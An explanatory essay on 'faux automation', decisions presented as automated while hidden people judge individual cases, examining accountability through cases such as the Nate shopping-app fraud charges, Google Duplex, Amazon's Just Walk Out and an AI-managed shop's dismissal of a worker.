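# Accountability for human judgment in decisions that look automated

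## What is a decision that only looks automated?

Companies and public bodies use software to help decide who gets a loan, which posts stay online and whose account stays open. Sometimes the software decides every case alone, but in other systems people decide some or all of the cases while the person affected sees only a score or an automatic message. The term "faux automation" refers to systems that appear fully automated even though a person has real influence over individual cases. These systems create an accountability problem because someone who believes a machine decided has little reason to ask which person did, or who should answer for the result.

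In a hypothetical case, a woman who sells second-hand bicycles through an online marketplace cannot log in and finds an email: "Our system has detected a breach of our rules and suspended your account." The software had only found a weak match between one of her listings and a report of a stolen bicycle, and had put the case in a queue. A contractor at an outsourcing firm opened it, looked at two photographs, and pressed "suspend" after about forty seconds, though a colleague might have pressed "dismiss".

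The seller is the affected person. The contractor is the decider, the person whose judgment settles or substantially shapes an individual case. The answerable party is the person or organisation that must explain the suspension and bear the consequences if it was wrong. This may well be the marketplace, because it wrote the rules, hired the outsourcing firm and sent the email. A forum is anyone with the right to demand the explanation, such as a court, a regulator, an employer, the press or the seller herself.

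Suppose the email had credited "a member of our team" with the decision, but the contractor could only confirm whatever the software proposed. A person would then appear to decide without having any real influence on the result. This reverse case is called rubber-stamping. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control*, calls it "quasi-automation" and gives the example of the human driver of a partly self-driving car. Drivers need around ten seconds to take back basic control and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control, so they can do little in a sudden emergency, but they can still be held liable. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, use their title word, modelled on "greenwashing", for advertising a "human in the loop" who has no evident effect on decisions.

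### Appearance and fact

Debates about the "human in the loop" are usually about whether a person takes part in a decision. In *Strange Loops*, Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019) also asked whether a person appears to take part, and classified decisions by the answers to both questions.

| | A person is in the loop | No person is in the loop |
|---|---|---|
| A person appears to be in the loop | Manifest humanity: a doctor makes a diagnosis with the help of imaging technology | Skeuomorphic humanity: a chatbot passes for a human agent |
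| No person appears to be in the loop | Faux automation: a remote driver steers a robot that seems to steer itself | Full automation: a lottery picks the winners |

"Skeuomorphic" is a designer's word for a feature that imitates an older version of the same thing, like the shutter click of a phone camera that has no shutter. The cell with that name also includes cases that involve real people. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues describe a clerk at a motor-vehicle office who turns a driver away because the insurance card is on a phone and not on paper. The clerk seems open to persuasion but has no authority to make an exception. Rubber-stamping is the part of this cell where a real person is present.

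Brennan-Marquez and colleagues consider a human to be in the loop when a machine does the first sorting of cases and a person then has some meaningful influence over what happens to particular ones. The influence may be procedural, such as moving a case up a queue or deciding which cases deserve more resources. It may also affect the outcome, such as granting or refusing a benefit or choosing the reasons given for it. Either way, the person must have discretion in the individual case, which the contractor with two buttons has and the clerk lacks. This definition follows European data-protection guidance, under which routinely applying a machine's output without actually influencing the result does not count as human involvement.

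The definition leaves out the people who design a system, write its code or label the examples from which it learns. Their work affects how the system handles cases in general, but they don't decide individual cases. Leaving them out doesn't imply that their work is unimportant. But if it counted, every system would have a human in the loop and none would be fully automated. Wilson and colleagues recommend much the same distinction, telling readers to ask first whether the human takes part in training the system or in making its decisions.

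The definition is slightly imprecise. Read strictly, the requirement that a machine sort the cases first would exclude the robot with a remote driver, which the paper uses to illustrate faux automation. It also lists the Amazon staff who listened to Alexa recordings to improve the software, which looks more like development than deciding anyone's case. The simpler wording used above, real influence over individual cases, includes the robot but not the listeners.

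A rival definition looks at causation instead of discretion. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, place a person in the loop only if the process can produce no decision without that person's contribution. The person is then a "gate". Someone who can stop or change a decision that would otherwise go ahead is a "switch", and is merely "on" the loop. The two definitions disagree in both directions:

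- A contractor who must click "confirm" before any suspension takes effect, and who has no authority to do anything else, is in the loop for Baum and Laux, who count a mandatory sign-off however routine it is. For Brennan-Marquez and colleagues this contractor is outside it.
- A supervisor who may reverse any suspension, but whom the process does not need, is only on the loop for Baum and Laux. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues, who count the power to override, would put the supervisor in.

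The causal version is probably clearer for an engineer who has to diagram the process, but the discretion test works better for questions of accountability, since a person with no choice has no judgment to explain. Baum and Laux would not object much, since they offer their categories as descriptions and add that people also need the capacity, information and authority to make their position effective.

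### The claim and its two questions

Brennan-Marquez and colleagues suspect that a system that relies on human judgment should almost never look automated. One reason is that people are entitled to know how the world they live in works. The other is that when a decision rests on someone's judgment, people nearly always want to know who was trusted to make it and who ought to answer for the outcome. They write that a "veneer of automation" necessarily "shuts that inquiry down".

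That sentence covers two questions, which can have different answers. The first is who is entrusted to judge. It concerns selection and authority: who chose the contractor, what training came with the job, which rules applied, and how much time each case got. Anyone can ask this before a decision has gone wrong, and the answer need not include a name. The bicycle seller would learn a good deal from "temporary staff with two days' training". The second question is who answers for the outcome, meaning which party can be made to explain it and put things right. That party may not have judged anything. The marketplace could accept full responsibility for every suspension while refusing to tell anyone who reviews them, or publish a detailed account of its reviewers and leave the seller with nobody to complain to.

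"By necessity" is a strong claim, and the paper defends it only briefly, using content moderation as the example. Testing it requires a firmer idea of what it means to be accountable for something.

### What accountability requires

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the political scientist Mark Bovens, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens wanted a definition that researchers could check cases against, because people often use the word as general praise for decent, open administration.

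If the seller takes her suspension to a regulator with power over the marketplace, the marketplace must first explain what the software matched, what the contractor saw, and why that justified closing the account. A press release would not be enough, because it addresses nobody in particular and the company chooses what goes into it. The regulator can then ask why the marketplace relied on a weak match, or what anyone can learn from two photographs in forty seconds. Finally, the regulator reaches a judgment, and an order or a fine may follow. Bovens treats the possibility of consequences as essential because without it the actor is only supplying information. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because many ombudsmen cannot formally punish anyone but still secure redress, and because a forum may also approve and reward. Consequences can include bad publicity, and a body other than the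 forum may impose them.

It is less certain whether the seller herself is a forum. Bovens lists courts, elected representatives, auditors and professional bodies as possible forums. He also includes clients and interest groups, but notes that they often lack any power to judge or sanction. A seller whose help desk is free to ignore her can complain but do little else.

The definition also leaves open who must appear before the forum. Outsiders often cannot tell who contributed what to an organisation's conduct, which Bovens discusses as the "problem of many hands". He sets out four ways around it. A forum can hold the whole organisation to account, start with the person at the top, pick any member to answer for everyone, or judge each individual by their own contribution. Bovens thinks the individual approach is the most morally adequate, but it requires the most knowledge. Courts often prefer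 to deal with the organisation, which saves them from working out which official did what. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which combines Bovens's scheme with moral philosophy, also allows that an accountable actor need not have caused the harm directly. A rule may designate someone because of their wealth, their position in the hierarchy or their ability to explain what happened. So a regulator could call the marketplace to account without learning the contractor's name, if it could find out how the contractor worked.

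Three neighbouring ideas are easy to confuse with accountability.

Transparency means that information is available. If the marketplace announced on its website that contractors review some suspensions, it would be more transparent, but still no one would be obliged to justify the seller's suspension. Bovens regards open information as an important prerequisite for accountability, but says it does not by itself lead a specific forum to scrutinize anyone. Cooper and colleagues agree that transparency is necessary to identify the responsible parties but not sufficient to make them answer. The information does not always have to be public, since a regulator can question a company using records that nobody else sees.

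Causal responsibility is a link between what someone did and what followed. The contractor's click caused the suspension, because the account would have stayed open without it, but this settles little about blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists two further conditions that most accounts of moral responsibility share: the person must have been able to consider the likely consequences, and must have been free to act otherwise. Having only forty seconds and a strict quota weakens both conditions. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the nearest worker who is blamed for a failure despite having had little power to prevent it. Faux automation instead shifts blame away from people and onto a computer, which cannot be morally responsible.

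Legal liability concerns who broke the law and who must pay. An earlier version of the same Stanford Encyclopedia entry draws on the philosopher Joel Feinberg's analysis, in which liability typically requires that an act caused the harm, that the act was faulty because it made harm inappropriately likely, and that the harm was of the kind the fault made likely. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum advised keeping accountability separate from liability. Once someone has been found liable to compensate the victim, the others involved may not have to answer for the harm, whereas accountability extends to everyone who had a part in the outcome. A marketplace could meet a liability by paying the seller for her lost sales without explaining anything, while an ombudsman could obtain a full explanation and a change of practice but no money.

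### Three things that can be hidden

The two-by-two table treats appearance as a yes-or-no matter, which Brennan-Marquez and colleagues admit in a footnote is a simplification. People may know that a human being is in the loop and still misunderstand that person's role. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues also mention two distant relatives of faux automation. One is the firing squad, where everyone knows that people fired but nobody can tell who fired the fatal shot. The other is the court opinion that judges issue in the name of the whole court.

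An organisation can therefore hide three separate things:

- That a person took part. The email about "our system" conceals this.
- What that person did. The contractor may have weighed the evidence, glanced at it or merely confirmed a score, and "a member of our team reviewed your account" fits all of these.
- Who the person was. This can mean a legal name, but there are steps short of it. A reviewer code, a stable identifier that links one decider's cases without revealing the name, would let a forum see that the same contractor had suspended forty sellers on equally weak matches.

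Hiding the fact that a person took part in a decision normally also hides what that person did and who they were, since people don't ask about a reviewer they don't suspect exists. Revealing that a person took part does not reveal the other two facts, and either of those can be known without the other. A scientist may read an anonymous referee's full reasoning without learning the referee's name, and a litigant may know the names of all the judges on a panel without knowing which of them wrote the opinion. Rubber-stamping misleads only about what the person did, because someone did take part, perhaps under a real name and signature, but contributed nothing to the result.

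## Where do people decide behind systems presented as automatic?

People work out of sight behind shopping apps, telephone assistants, delivery robots and shop tills. Much of this work is clerical, such as typing out a handwritten receipt or copying an address into a form, and any two careful workers would produce the same result. The contractor who suspended the bicycle seller, by contrast, had a real choice, and people want to know who was trusted to make choices like that. Hidden clerical work mostly raises other concerns, such as privacy, pay and honesty towards customers and investors.

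Clerical mistakes can do a lot of damage. A laboratory technician who swaps two blood samples has exercised no discretion, but a patient may get the wrong treatment. So how much the hidden people could decide doesn't determine how much harm their mistakes could do.

### The Nate shopping app

Nate is probably the best-documented case of an app that ran on hidden labour, although no court has yet tested the evidence. Albert Saniger founded the company in 2018 and promised users that they could "skip the checkout" on any shopping website. When they found a pair of trainers, for example, they would press "buy" in the app, and AI would choose the size, fill in the billing and shipping details and confirm the purchase. In April 2025 the US Justice Department charged Saniger with fraud and published its allegations in a statement by the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Tech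 CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*.

According to the prosecutors, Nate told investors that the app could buy things online "without human intervention", apart from a few "edge cases", when the real automation rate was "effectively zero". Hundreds of contractors in a call centre in the Philippines, known as "purchasing assistants", completed the orders by hand. In the autumn of 2021, with the holiday season coming, Saniger also had engineers build bots to handle some of the orders, although he had previously told investors that Nate did not use "dumb bots".

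The contractors had little to decide, because the buyer had already picked the product. A mistake could mean the wrong size, a failed order or a wrong charge. Buyers also could not have known that their privacy was at stake, since a person filling in a checkout form sees the name, the address and presumably the payment details.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, filed a civil suit at the same time. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2025), the engineering leads regularly told Saniger that they had no working AI. In February 2020 an investor's employee asked how often a person had to step in, and Saniger answered that automation succeeded 93% to 97% of the time, and more than 99% on the sites that mattered most to Nate's customers. In June 2021 an employee confirmed in a message to him that the automation rate was "essentially zero". That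 month Nate closed a funding round of about $34 million, and Saniger sold $3 million of his own shares.

Most of the staff did not know this. The SEC alleges that Saniger told the automation engineers not to discuss their progress with colleagues. The U.S. Attorney's Office adds that he restricted access to a dashboard showing the automation rate and gave false reasons for the secrecy, such as calling the figures a "trade secret".

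Investors could not easily find out by testing the app either. A person can complete a purchase at least as well as a program can, so a successful order doesn't show which one handled it. At least one investor's employee did buy something with the app. According to the SEC, Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations and gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses so that workers would complete those investors' orders promptly.

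In June 2022 the technology publication The Information cast doubt on Nate's use of AI. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026), Saniger then allegedly claimed that Nate used "humans-in-the-loop" only for payment risks, for labelling data and training, and for those same edge cases. That claim disclosed that people took part but still hid what they did. Nate failed to raise more money and closed in January 2023, and its investors lost nearly all of the tens of millions of dollars they had put in.

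Saniger pleaded not guilty in December 2025 and left custody on a $250,000 bond that lets him live in Spain, MLex reported in *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025). In June 2026 Quinn Emanuel described the criminal and civil cases as still at an early stage, with pretrial motions due in September and a status conference set for 5 November. The firm called the matter the first of its kind to head for trial. Companies and executives accused of "AI washing", or exaggerating what their AI does, had mostly settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so courts have said little about the limits of liability.

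Both sets of charges concern the deception of investors. Saniger faces one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years, and the SEC relies on laws against cheating people who buy shares. No charge concerns the contractors or the shoppers, whose personal details passed through a call centre. In Bovens's terms, the investors, unlike the shoppers, found a forum with the power to demand an explanation.

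Securities law punishes false statements about a product, and hidden human labour is one of many things that can make a statement false. Quinn Emanuel groups the case with that of Nikola, an electric truck maker that hid no workers but released a promotional video in which a prototype appeared to drive along a road when it was rolling down a slope.

The SEC's case against Presto Automation was similar. Presto sold a voice system for drive-through restaurants and claimed that it removed the need for people to take orders. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025), the SEC alleged that the vast majority of orders needed human intervention, and the company settled in January 2025. A wrong order does a customer little harm, but investors may have valued the company on the belief that its system no longer needed staff.

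### Phone calls, public records and shop tills

Google's Duplex is an assistant that telephones restaurants and hairdressers to make bookings. When Google demonstrated it in 2018, critics objected that it sounded human, complete with pauses and "mm-hmm"s, and did not tell the person who answered that it was a machine. Google promised that a later version would identify itself. A year later, Google told the New York Times that a person had started about 25% of the calls and had stepped in during about 15% of the calls that software had started. People therefore took part in roughly 36% of all calls (25% plus 15% of the other 75%). Brennan-Marquez and colleagues point out that software was passed off as a person to those who answered the phone, and people were passed off as software to Google's customers.

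A caller booking a table has some discretion, such as whether to accept eight o'clock when the customer asked for seven. A bad decision usually results in an inconvenient reservation, which the customer can call back to change. Google has kept developing the idea of phoning businesses for customers, and in July 2025 it began offering a search feature across the United States that calls local businesses to ask about prices and availability.

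Clerical mistakes can affect the public, as they did at Captricity, a company that turned images of its customers' paper forms into data. The forms included the campaign finance reports of candidates for the US Senate, who still filed on paper. In 2018 the Center for Public Integrity, a non-profit newsroom, found widespread errors in the records. Workers who prepared the images for automated processing had mislabelled them. These workers were not supposed to exercise any discretion, but voters and journalists use the records to see who pays for a campaign, and nobody reading a wrong entry would have guessed that a worker had caused it. Later that year Congress required Senate candidates to file electronically, which removed most of the need to retype the reports.

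The expense-report app Expensify advertised "smart" scanning of receipts, but in 2017 it emerged that workers hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for very small tasks, were transcribing some of the receipts. Customers worried more about strangers reading where they had eaten, stayed and seen a doctor than about typing errors.

Amazon's Just Walk Out shops are harder to classify. Cameras and sensors track what customers take from the shelves, so customers can leave without stopping at a till and receive a bill afterwards. In April 2024 The Information reported that about 1,000 people in India helped run the system, and that staff had reviewed around 700 of every 1,000 sales in 2022. Amazon disputed this. It said that software produced the receipts without anyone watching shoppers live. It said the staff mainly labelled video to improve the software, and also checked the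 small minority of visits in which the software could not identify with confidence what someone had taken. Amazon was then removing the system from its own large US supermarkets but continued to sell it to other shops.

The disagreement is partly about numbers, which outsiders can't check, and partly about what counts as deciding. Labelling last month's video to improve the software doesn't change last month's bills, but a worker who reviews an uncertain visit and concludes that the customer took two yoghurts has decided what that customer pays. The sum is small and a refund is easy, but the worker is still making a factual judgment about a particular person, and two reviewers might interpret an obscured hand differently. By Amazon's own account, therefore, some hidden workers did decide what customers paid, though far fewer than the headlines implied.

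### Robots with remote drivers

In 2019, small four-wheeled robots called Kiwibots delivered food around the University of California, Berkeley. They seemed to find their own way, but workers in Colombia sent each robot directions every five to ten seconds. The company called this "parallel autonomy". Brennan-Marquez and colleagues report that it saved the cost of sophisticated sensors and that the operators earned less than $2 an hour. Operators make many small choices about when to cross and which way to turn. Most of these choices affect no one, but a bad one could trip a pedestrian. Remote staff who assist driverless cars face the same kind of choices with a much heavier machine.

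Remote operators of home robots can also see and hear the household. People who believe that a robot is acting on its own may say or do things in front of it that they would keep from a stranger. Some manufacturers have been open about using remote operators. When the Japanese firm Mira Robotics announced its "robot butler" in 2019, it said that a remote worker would control the machine for harder tasks such as folding clothes. In October 2025, 1X began taking orders for Neo, a humanoid home robot, and told buyers that a remote operator could, with the owner's permission, guide it through chores it had not yet learned. Because buyers know about this, these robots are not faux automation to them, but visitors to the house may be unaware of the operator.

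### The dismissal credited to an AI manager

In August 2026 newspapers reported that an AI had fired a person. The AI was Luna, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 that runs Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. In April the startup Andon Labs had given Luna $100,000, a company credit card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Luna hired the staff, one of whom was late for 17 of 23 shifts. The headline of The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) described the "AI store manager" as firing the employee, and Andon Labs wrote that, to its knowledge, no AI boss had done this before.

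The logs show a good deal of human involvement in the decision. Stan (2026) explains in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna, the AI manager, had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. Luna issued warnings and arranged extra training, but took no action under the contract. Staff at Andon Labs eventually told it to search its memory for the policy and assess the worker again.

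According to *AI-Informed Dismissal* (Corbeels, 2026), Luna first recommended a formal warning. A human manager then told it about earlier offline conversations concerning the employee's performance and asked whether the employee was still a good fit. After this, Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

So people raised the question, supplied evidence that Luna did not have, and approved the result. This easily counts as real influence over an individual case. Luna also contributed, since it had kept the attendance record, issued the earlier warnings, and made the recommendation. Nobody outside the lab can know whether the manager would have overruled Luna if it had recommended a warning again. But if the worker wanted to challenge the dismissal, it would be most useful to ask who took part in the offline conversations, what they said,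 and whether the worker ever had a chance to reply. A worker who believed that "the AI" had decided would be more likely to ask about the software.

This is the most consequential of the recent cases because a wrong decision could leave someone without a job. Andon Labs had prepared for that by formally employing all the staff itself, with guaranteed pay and full legal protections, so that nobody's livelihood would depend on an AI's judgment alone. The lab is therefore clearly answerable for the decision. Lukas Petersson, one of its founders, said a human boss would probably have fired the employee much sooner.

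Andon Labs acknowledged in its own post that it had intervened, and most of the detail comes from logs it shared. The firing looked more automated as others retold the story. *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, states that the AI fired the employee and mentions no human reviewer. Software wrote that summary, and the OECD warns readers not to treat it as the organization's official view.

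The lab had some reason to prefer the simpler version, since an experiment in machine autonomy attracts more attention when the machine acts alone. When readers asked for logs separating human decisions from AI ones, *On Running a Real Business*, a post in the voice of Luna, replied that Luna made dozens of decisions a day, such as setting prices and staff schedules, most of them without human input. That may well be true of routine decisions such as ordering tinned fish, but the dismissal did involve human input. A general figure for how autonomous a system is can therefore mislead people about the rare cases that matter most.

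### Why organisations conceal people

The best-documented motive is raising money from investors. A program can handle another thousand orders at almost no extra cost, whereas a call centre must pay for each one, so a company looks far more valuable if it has automated its work. The SEC argues that Nate's claims about neural networks mattered because they shaped investors' view of how "scalable" the technology was. Theranos, the blood-testing company, had a similar incentive. It raised more than $700 million by promising a revolutionary machine, while technicians ran most samples on commercially available equipment.

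Cost is a better explanation for why organisations use people than for why they hide them. Remote drivers can be cheaper than sensors, and one estimate put average earnings on Mechanical Turk at about $2 an hour. Hiding the workers may help keep costs down, because customers who don't know about them won't object to their low pay. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues make this point about poor treatment in general, including the distress of content moderators who look at violent material all day.

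Many developers also see human labour as a temporary step. They expect to automate a task fully and use people to keep the service running until they can. This approach has a respectable precedent in "Wizard of Oz" experiments, which date from the 1980s. In these, a researcher secretly controls a system that participants believe is automatic, to learn how people would use such a system before anyone has built it. However, study participants have ethical safeguards that customers lack, and a study ends, whereas full automation may never arrive. Nate had bought AI technology from another firm and hired data scientists to develop it, so Saniger may have sincerely expected it to work one day, but the charges concern what he told investors about its state at the time.

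Companies also say they need to keep their methods secret, sometimes with good reason. A marketplace that published exactly what its fraud reviewers look for would help fraudsters. That is a reason to withhold the checklist, but it gives little support to hiding that reviewers exist. Nate had a weaker case for calling a percentage on a dashboard a "trade secret", because nobody could learn how the software works from it, and Saniger was keeping it from Nate's own employees.

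Some organisations probably keep quiet about the people behind their systems because customers would object to being observed. Amazon marketed one of its Alexa devices for the bedroom, and owners who had accepted that software would process their speech were unhappy to learn in 2019 that employees listened to some of the recordings.

Avoiding blame is the motive most relevant to accountability, but it has the least evidence. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues argue convincingly that people who think a machine decided will direct their anger at automation and overlook the human process that caused the mistake. But an organisation can benefit from this effect of concealment without having planned it. None of the cases above includes a document in which someone proposes hiding the reviewers to avoid blame. This may be partly because of who investigated. Prosecutors building a case that a company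 misled investors look for lies about its technology and have little reason to ask how it handled complaints.

### The people who rate AI models

AI developers depend on another large group of people whom users rarely see. To train a chatbot, a developer typically shows a person two answers to the same question and asks which is better. The developer collects many of these choices and adjusts the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. Other raters score a model's answers in tests, and developers use the scores to decide whether a new version is better.

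Rating chatbot answers often takes judgment. When someone asks about chest pain, one answer might tell them to see a doctor at once while another explains the possible causes in detail. Reasonable raters will disagree about which is better, and a model trained on cautious raters will behave differently from one trained on raters who value detail. But a rater does not decide anybody's case. By the time someone with chest pain uses the chatbot, the rating has been combined with many thousands of others, and nobody can trace the answer back to it. Withdrawing one rating would also not noticeably change anyone's answer, whereas the bicycle seller gets her account back if the marketplace overrules its contractor.

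Raters therefore fall outside faux automation, and it would make little sense for the person with chest pain to demand a particular rater's name or reasons. That person could more sensibly ask the developer how it chose the raters, what instructions and pay they received, and what it did when they disagreed. The developer can answer for all of this because it set the terms of the work.

Developers have disclosed little about it. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI companies on what they publish. Its first edition, in 2023, scored ten companies on whether they disclosed who employed the people producing their training data, where those people lived, what they were paid and what instructions they followed. On average, the companies received less than a fifth of the available points on these questions. Openness in general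 has not improved since. The average score across all topics fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the 2025 edition covered a somewhat different set of companies and questions.

Even a developer may not know whose judgment it is buying. In September 2026, news reports said that OpenAI contractors had been removed for using AI in their work. A rater who copies a chatbot's verdict is like the clerk who only appears to decide, except that the developer paying for a human opinion is the one likely to be misled. Training on such ratings could also pass one model's tendencies on to the next while everyone involved believes that people chose them. A developer can look for this by comparing raters' choices with a chatbot's, but it has to be able to link each rater's work over time. A reviewer code would be enough for that.

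## Why does hiding the person who judges block accountability?

Brennan-Marquez and colleagues make their argument about accountability in a few sentences. Spelled out, it runs as follows:

1. A person's judgment settled or shaped the case, so the result may have depended on that person's training, instructions, workload, interests and reasons.
2. A forum that wants to know whether the decision was justified has to ask about those things.
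3. The forum will ask only if it knows, or at least suspects, that there was a decider.
4. An automated appearance leads the forum to believe that there was none.
5. The forum therefore asks nothing about a decider, and complaints are about the software.
6. Any remedy that follows is meant for a software fault, so it may leave the real fault alone or make it worse.

The argument needs the first step. With clerical work, such as typing out a receipt, learning about the worker adds little.

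"By necessity" looks too strong for the third step. A regulator with the power to inspect records can routinely ask every company whether anyone reviewed a case. Even without that power, the Center for Public Integrity traced errors in campaign finance records to Captricity's workers. An automated appearance mainly misleads people who have no other information, and these are usually the people affected. But even someone who suspects that a person is involved may not learn the truth. According to the SEC, an investor's employee asked Nate how often a person had to step in and got a false answer. The bicycle seller, who has only a complaint form, is in a weaker position than that investor, who had money to offer and could press for details.

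Brennan-Marquez and colleagues describe rubber-stamping as thwarting a complaint and faux automation as misdirecting it. A driver who pleads with a rubber-stamping clerk is talking to someone who cannot help. With faux automation, someone could have decided otherwise, but nobody pleads with that person.

People can direct their anger about machines at the wrong targets. After a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, people attacked other self-driving cars and harassed passengers unconnected with the crash. Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, suggest that this may be an example of what the philosopher John Danaher calls a "retribution gap": people want to punish someone for a harm, but a machine caused it and there is no suitable person to punish. Faux automation can make such a gap seem to exist when there is a suitable person to punish.

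### One suspension, two diagnoses

Suppose the bicycle was the seller's own and she complains to a regulator. The email said that "our system" had detected a breach, so an investigator who believes it will look for a software error. If the investigator knew about the contractor, they would also examine the contractor's judgment.

| | If the investigator suspects the software | If the investigator suspects the review |
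|---|---|---|
| Questions | What did the software compare? How strong must a match be before the software acts? How often is it wrong? | What did the reviewer see? What did the instructions say about weak matches? How many cases an hour did the quota demand? Did the reviewer have any connection with the seller or a rival? |
| Evidence | The match score, the threshold and test results on past listings | The two photographs, the instructions, the time record, the reviewer's other cases and a second reviewer's opinion of the file |
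| Remedy | Raise the threshold, or retrain or withdraw the software | Reopen this case and similar ones, change the instructions or the quota, retrain the reviewer, or keep the reviewer away from cases involving a conflict of interest |

In this example the software found a weak match and passed it to a person, as its designers intended. An investigator who doesn't know about that person may conclude that the software suspends accounts too readily and order the marketplace to raise the threshold. Fewer weak matches would then reach the queue, which would spare some honest sellers. But the contractors would still spend forty seconds on each remaining match, and some stolen bicycles that a careful reviewer would have caught would stay on sale.

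Another common response to mistakes by automated systems is to demand human review. The marketplace could agree to that and change nothing, because the seller lost her account through a human review. A campaign to ban automated suspensions could also succeed without changing anything.

More automation might have helped her, since software that dismissed every match below a certain score would have left her account open. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues find it almost ironic that people may blame automation for a problem that automation could solve. They also see a broader problem for democratic control, because the public can't sensibly debate whether to automate a kind of decision if it wrongly believes that someone already has.

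Even if the review went wrong, the contractor may not be to blame. If the quota allowed only forty seconds a case, whoever set it is mostly at fault, but an investigator can't discover the quota without knowing there was a reviewer. The software and the reviewer may also have contributed to the error together. For example, the contractor's screen may have displayed "match found" without showing how weak the match was. An investigator who only tested the software or only questioned the contractor would miss this.

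### The objection that the organisation answers anyway

The marketplace might reply that none of this should matter to the seller. It suspended her account, so a court or regulator can order it to restore the account and pay for her lost sales, whoever made the decision. Blaming a machine doesn't always work, either. *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021), an earlier version of the paper by Feier and colleagues, recounts how the airline Lufthansa blamed its booking system for higher fares. The head of Germany's cartel office replied that "companies can't hide behind algorithms".

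On this view, regulators need only look at results. A regulator could take a random sample of suspensions, ask experts to re-examine them, publish the share that were wrong, and fine the marketplace if that share was too high. The marketplace knows its own operations best and could find the cheapest way to improve. The contractors would keep their privacy and be harder for outsiders to scapegoat.

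An organisation can be answerable for an outcome even if everyone believes that its software decided, so the seller may still have someone to pursue when the person who judged is hidden. An error rate can also reveal a problem that no single complaint would, and gives the organisation a reason to fix that problem.

An error rate shows that mistakes happen but not why. Suppose that ten reviewers each suspend 1,000 accounts, and that 8% of the suspensions are wrong. Every reviewer might be getting 8% wrong because the instructions are unclear, or nine reviewers might make no mistakes while a careless tenth gets 80% wrong. Clearer instructions would probably help in the first case but might do nothing in the second, where someone needs to retrain or replace the careless reviewer and recheck that reviewer's 1,000 suspensions. Nobody can tell which has happened without linking decisions to the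 people who made them.

Conflicts of interest are even harder to detect from statistics. Judges in the United States must step aside if they are biased or would appear to be. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues cite the Supreme Court case *Caperton v. A.T. Massey Coal* (2009). The head of a coal company had spent about $3 million helping to elect a judge to West Virginia's highest court. The judge later joined a 3–2 majority that threw out a $50 million verdict against the company. The Supreme Court ruled that the judge should have stepped aside. Figures on how often the West Virginia court overturned verdicts would not have revealed the judge's connection to the company.

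Measuring error rates also requires someone to know the right answer. Police records may show whether a bicycle was stolen, but when moderators judge whether a joke is abusive, an "error" may only mean that a second moderator disagreed with the first. Companies can count successful appeals instead, but that depends on people appealing. A seller who believes that software suspended her may see no point in explaining herself, and the company would then count her suspension as correct.

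Decisions need to be linked to people, but the public doesn't have to be able to make the link. The marketplace could privately trace its mistakes to particular reviewers and correct them, and a large enough fine would give it a reason to. An outside forum is more necessary when mistakes do the organisation little harm, as when a large marketplace loses one seller of second-hand bicycles. Outside scrutiny also matters when the managers running the internal investigation set the quota that caused the mistakes, because they would have an interest in blaming the reviewers or the software.

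The objection is therefore stronger on who answers for the outcome than on who was entrusted to judge. If the marketplace discloses nothing about its reviewers, outsiders cannot tell whether it was reasonable to give them the job.

### Disclosing a person's existence, role or name

The argument most strongly supports disclosing that a person took part, since the other questions depend on it. Telling the seller that a person reviewed her case would also take little effort, and it would not expose the contractor. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues similarly say one could argue that American free-speech principles require social media platforms to keep people involved in content moderation and to tell users about them. They add that this would bring the workers' labour and dignity into view, but they don't call for naming moderators.

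The argument also supports disclosing what the person did, in as much detail as each audience needs. A regulator investigating a pattern of wrongful suspensions would need the instructions, quotas and time records. The seller needs enough to contest her own case. If she learns that the reviewer saw only two photographs, she knows to send her purchase receipt for the bicycle. Telling her only that "a person reviewed your account" doesn't help her contest the decision.

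Disclosing names has much less support. Nobody needs a reviewer's name to judge whether two days' training was enough, and a reviewer code would be enough to find the one reviewer in ten who gets most cases wrong. The best argument for names is that sometimes only the affected person would recognise a conflict of interest. The marketplace may not know that a contractor is the seller's former business partner. But the seller could give it a list of people who should not handle her case, and the marketplace could check the list without telling her who the reviewer was. Such a list would be a poor substitute in a case like *Caperton*, where outsiders could object because they knew who the judge was and who had paid for the campaign.

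Brennan-Marquez and colleagues leave open whether some systems should rely on people and still look fully automated, though they struggle to think of an example. Their closest comparisons are the firing squad and the unsigned court opinion. These may justify keeping a name secret, but they offer little reason to pretend that no person made the decision.

### Experiments on blame

The argument depends on the assumption that people react differently when they think a machine made a decision. Psychologists and economists have tested related ideas, mostly by comparing reactions to people and to machines, but none of the experiments below tests faux automation directly. To do that, researchers would have to let participants believe that software had made a decision, tell only some of them about the person behind it, and record whom they questioned, what they asked and what remedy they wanted.

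#### Outrage at discrimination

*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) reports eight studies of biased hiring. In one, 770 Americans read about a technology company that hired almost no women because the first stage of screening gave women lower ratings. Some participants read that a human-resources specialist did the screening, and others read that an algorithm did. On a scale from 0 to 100, outrage averaged 73 when the specialist discriminated and 61 when the algorithm did.

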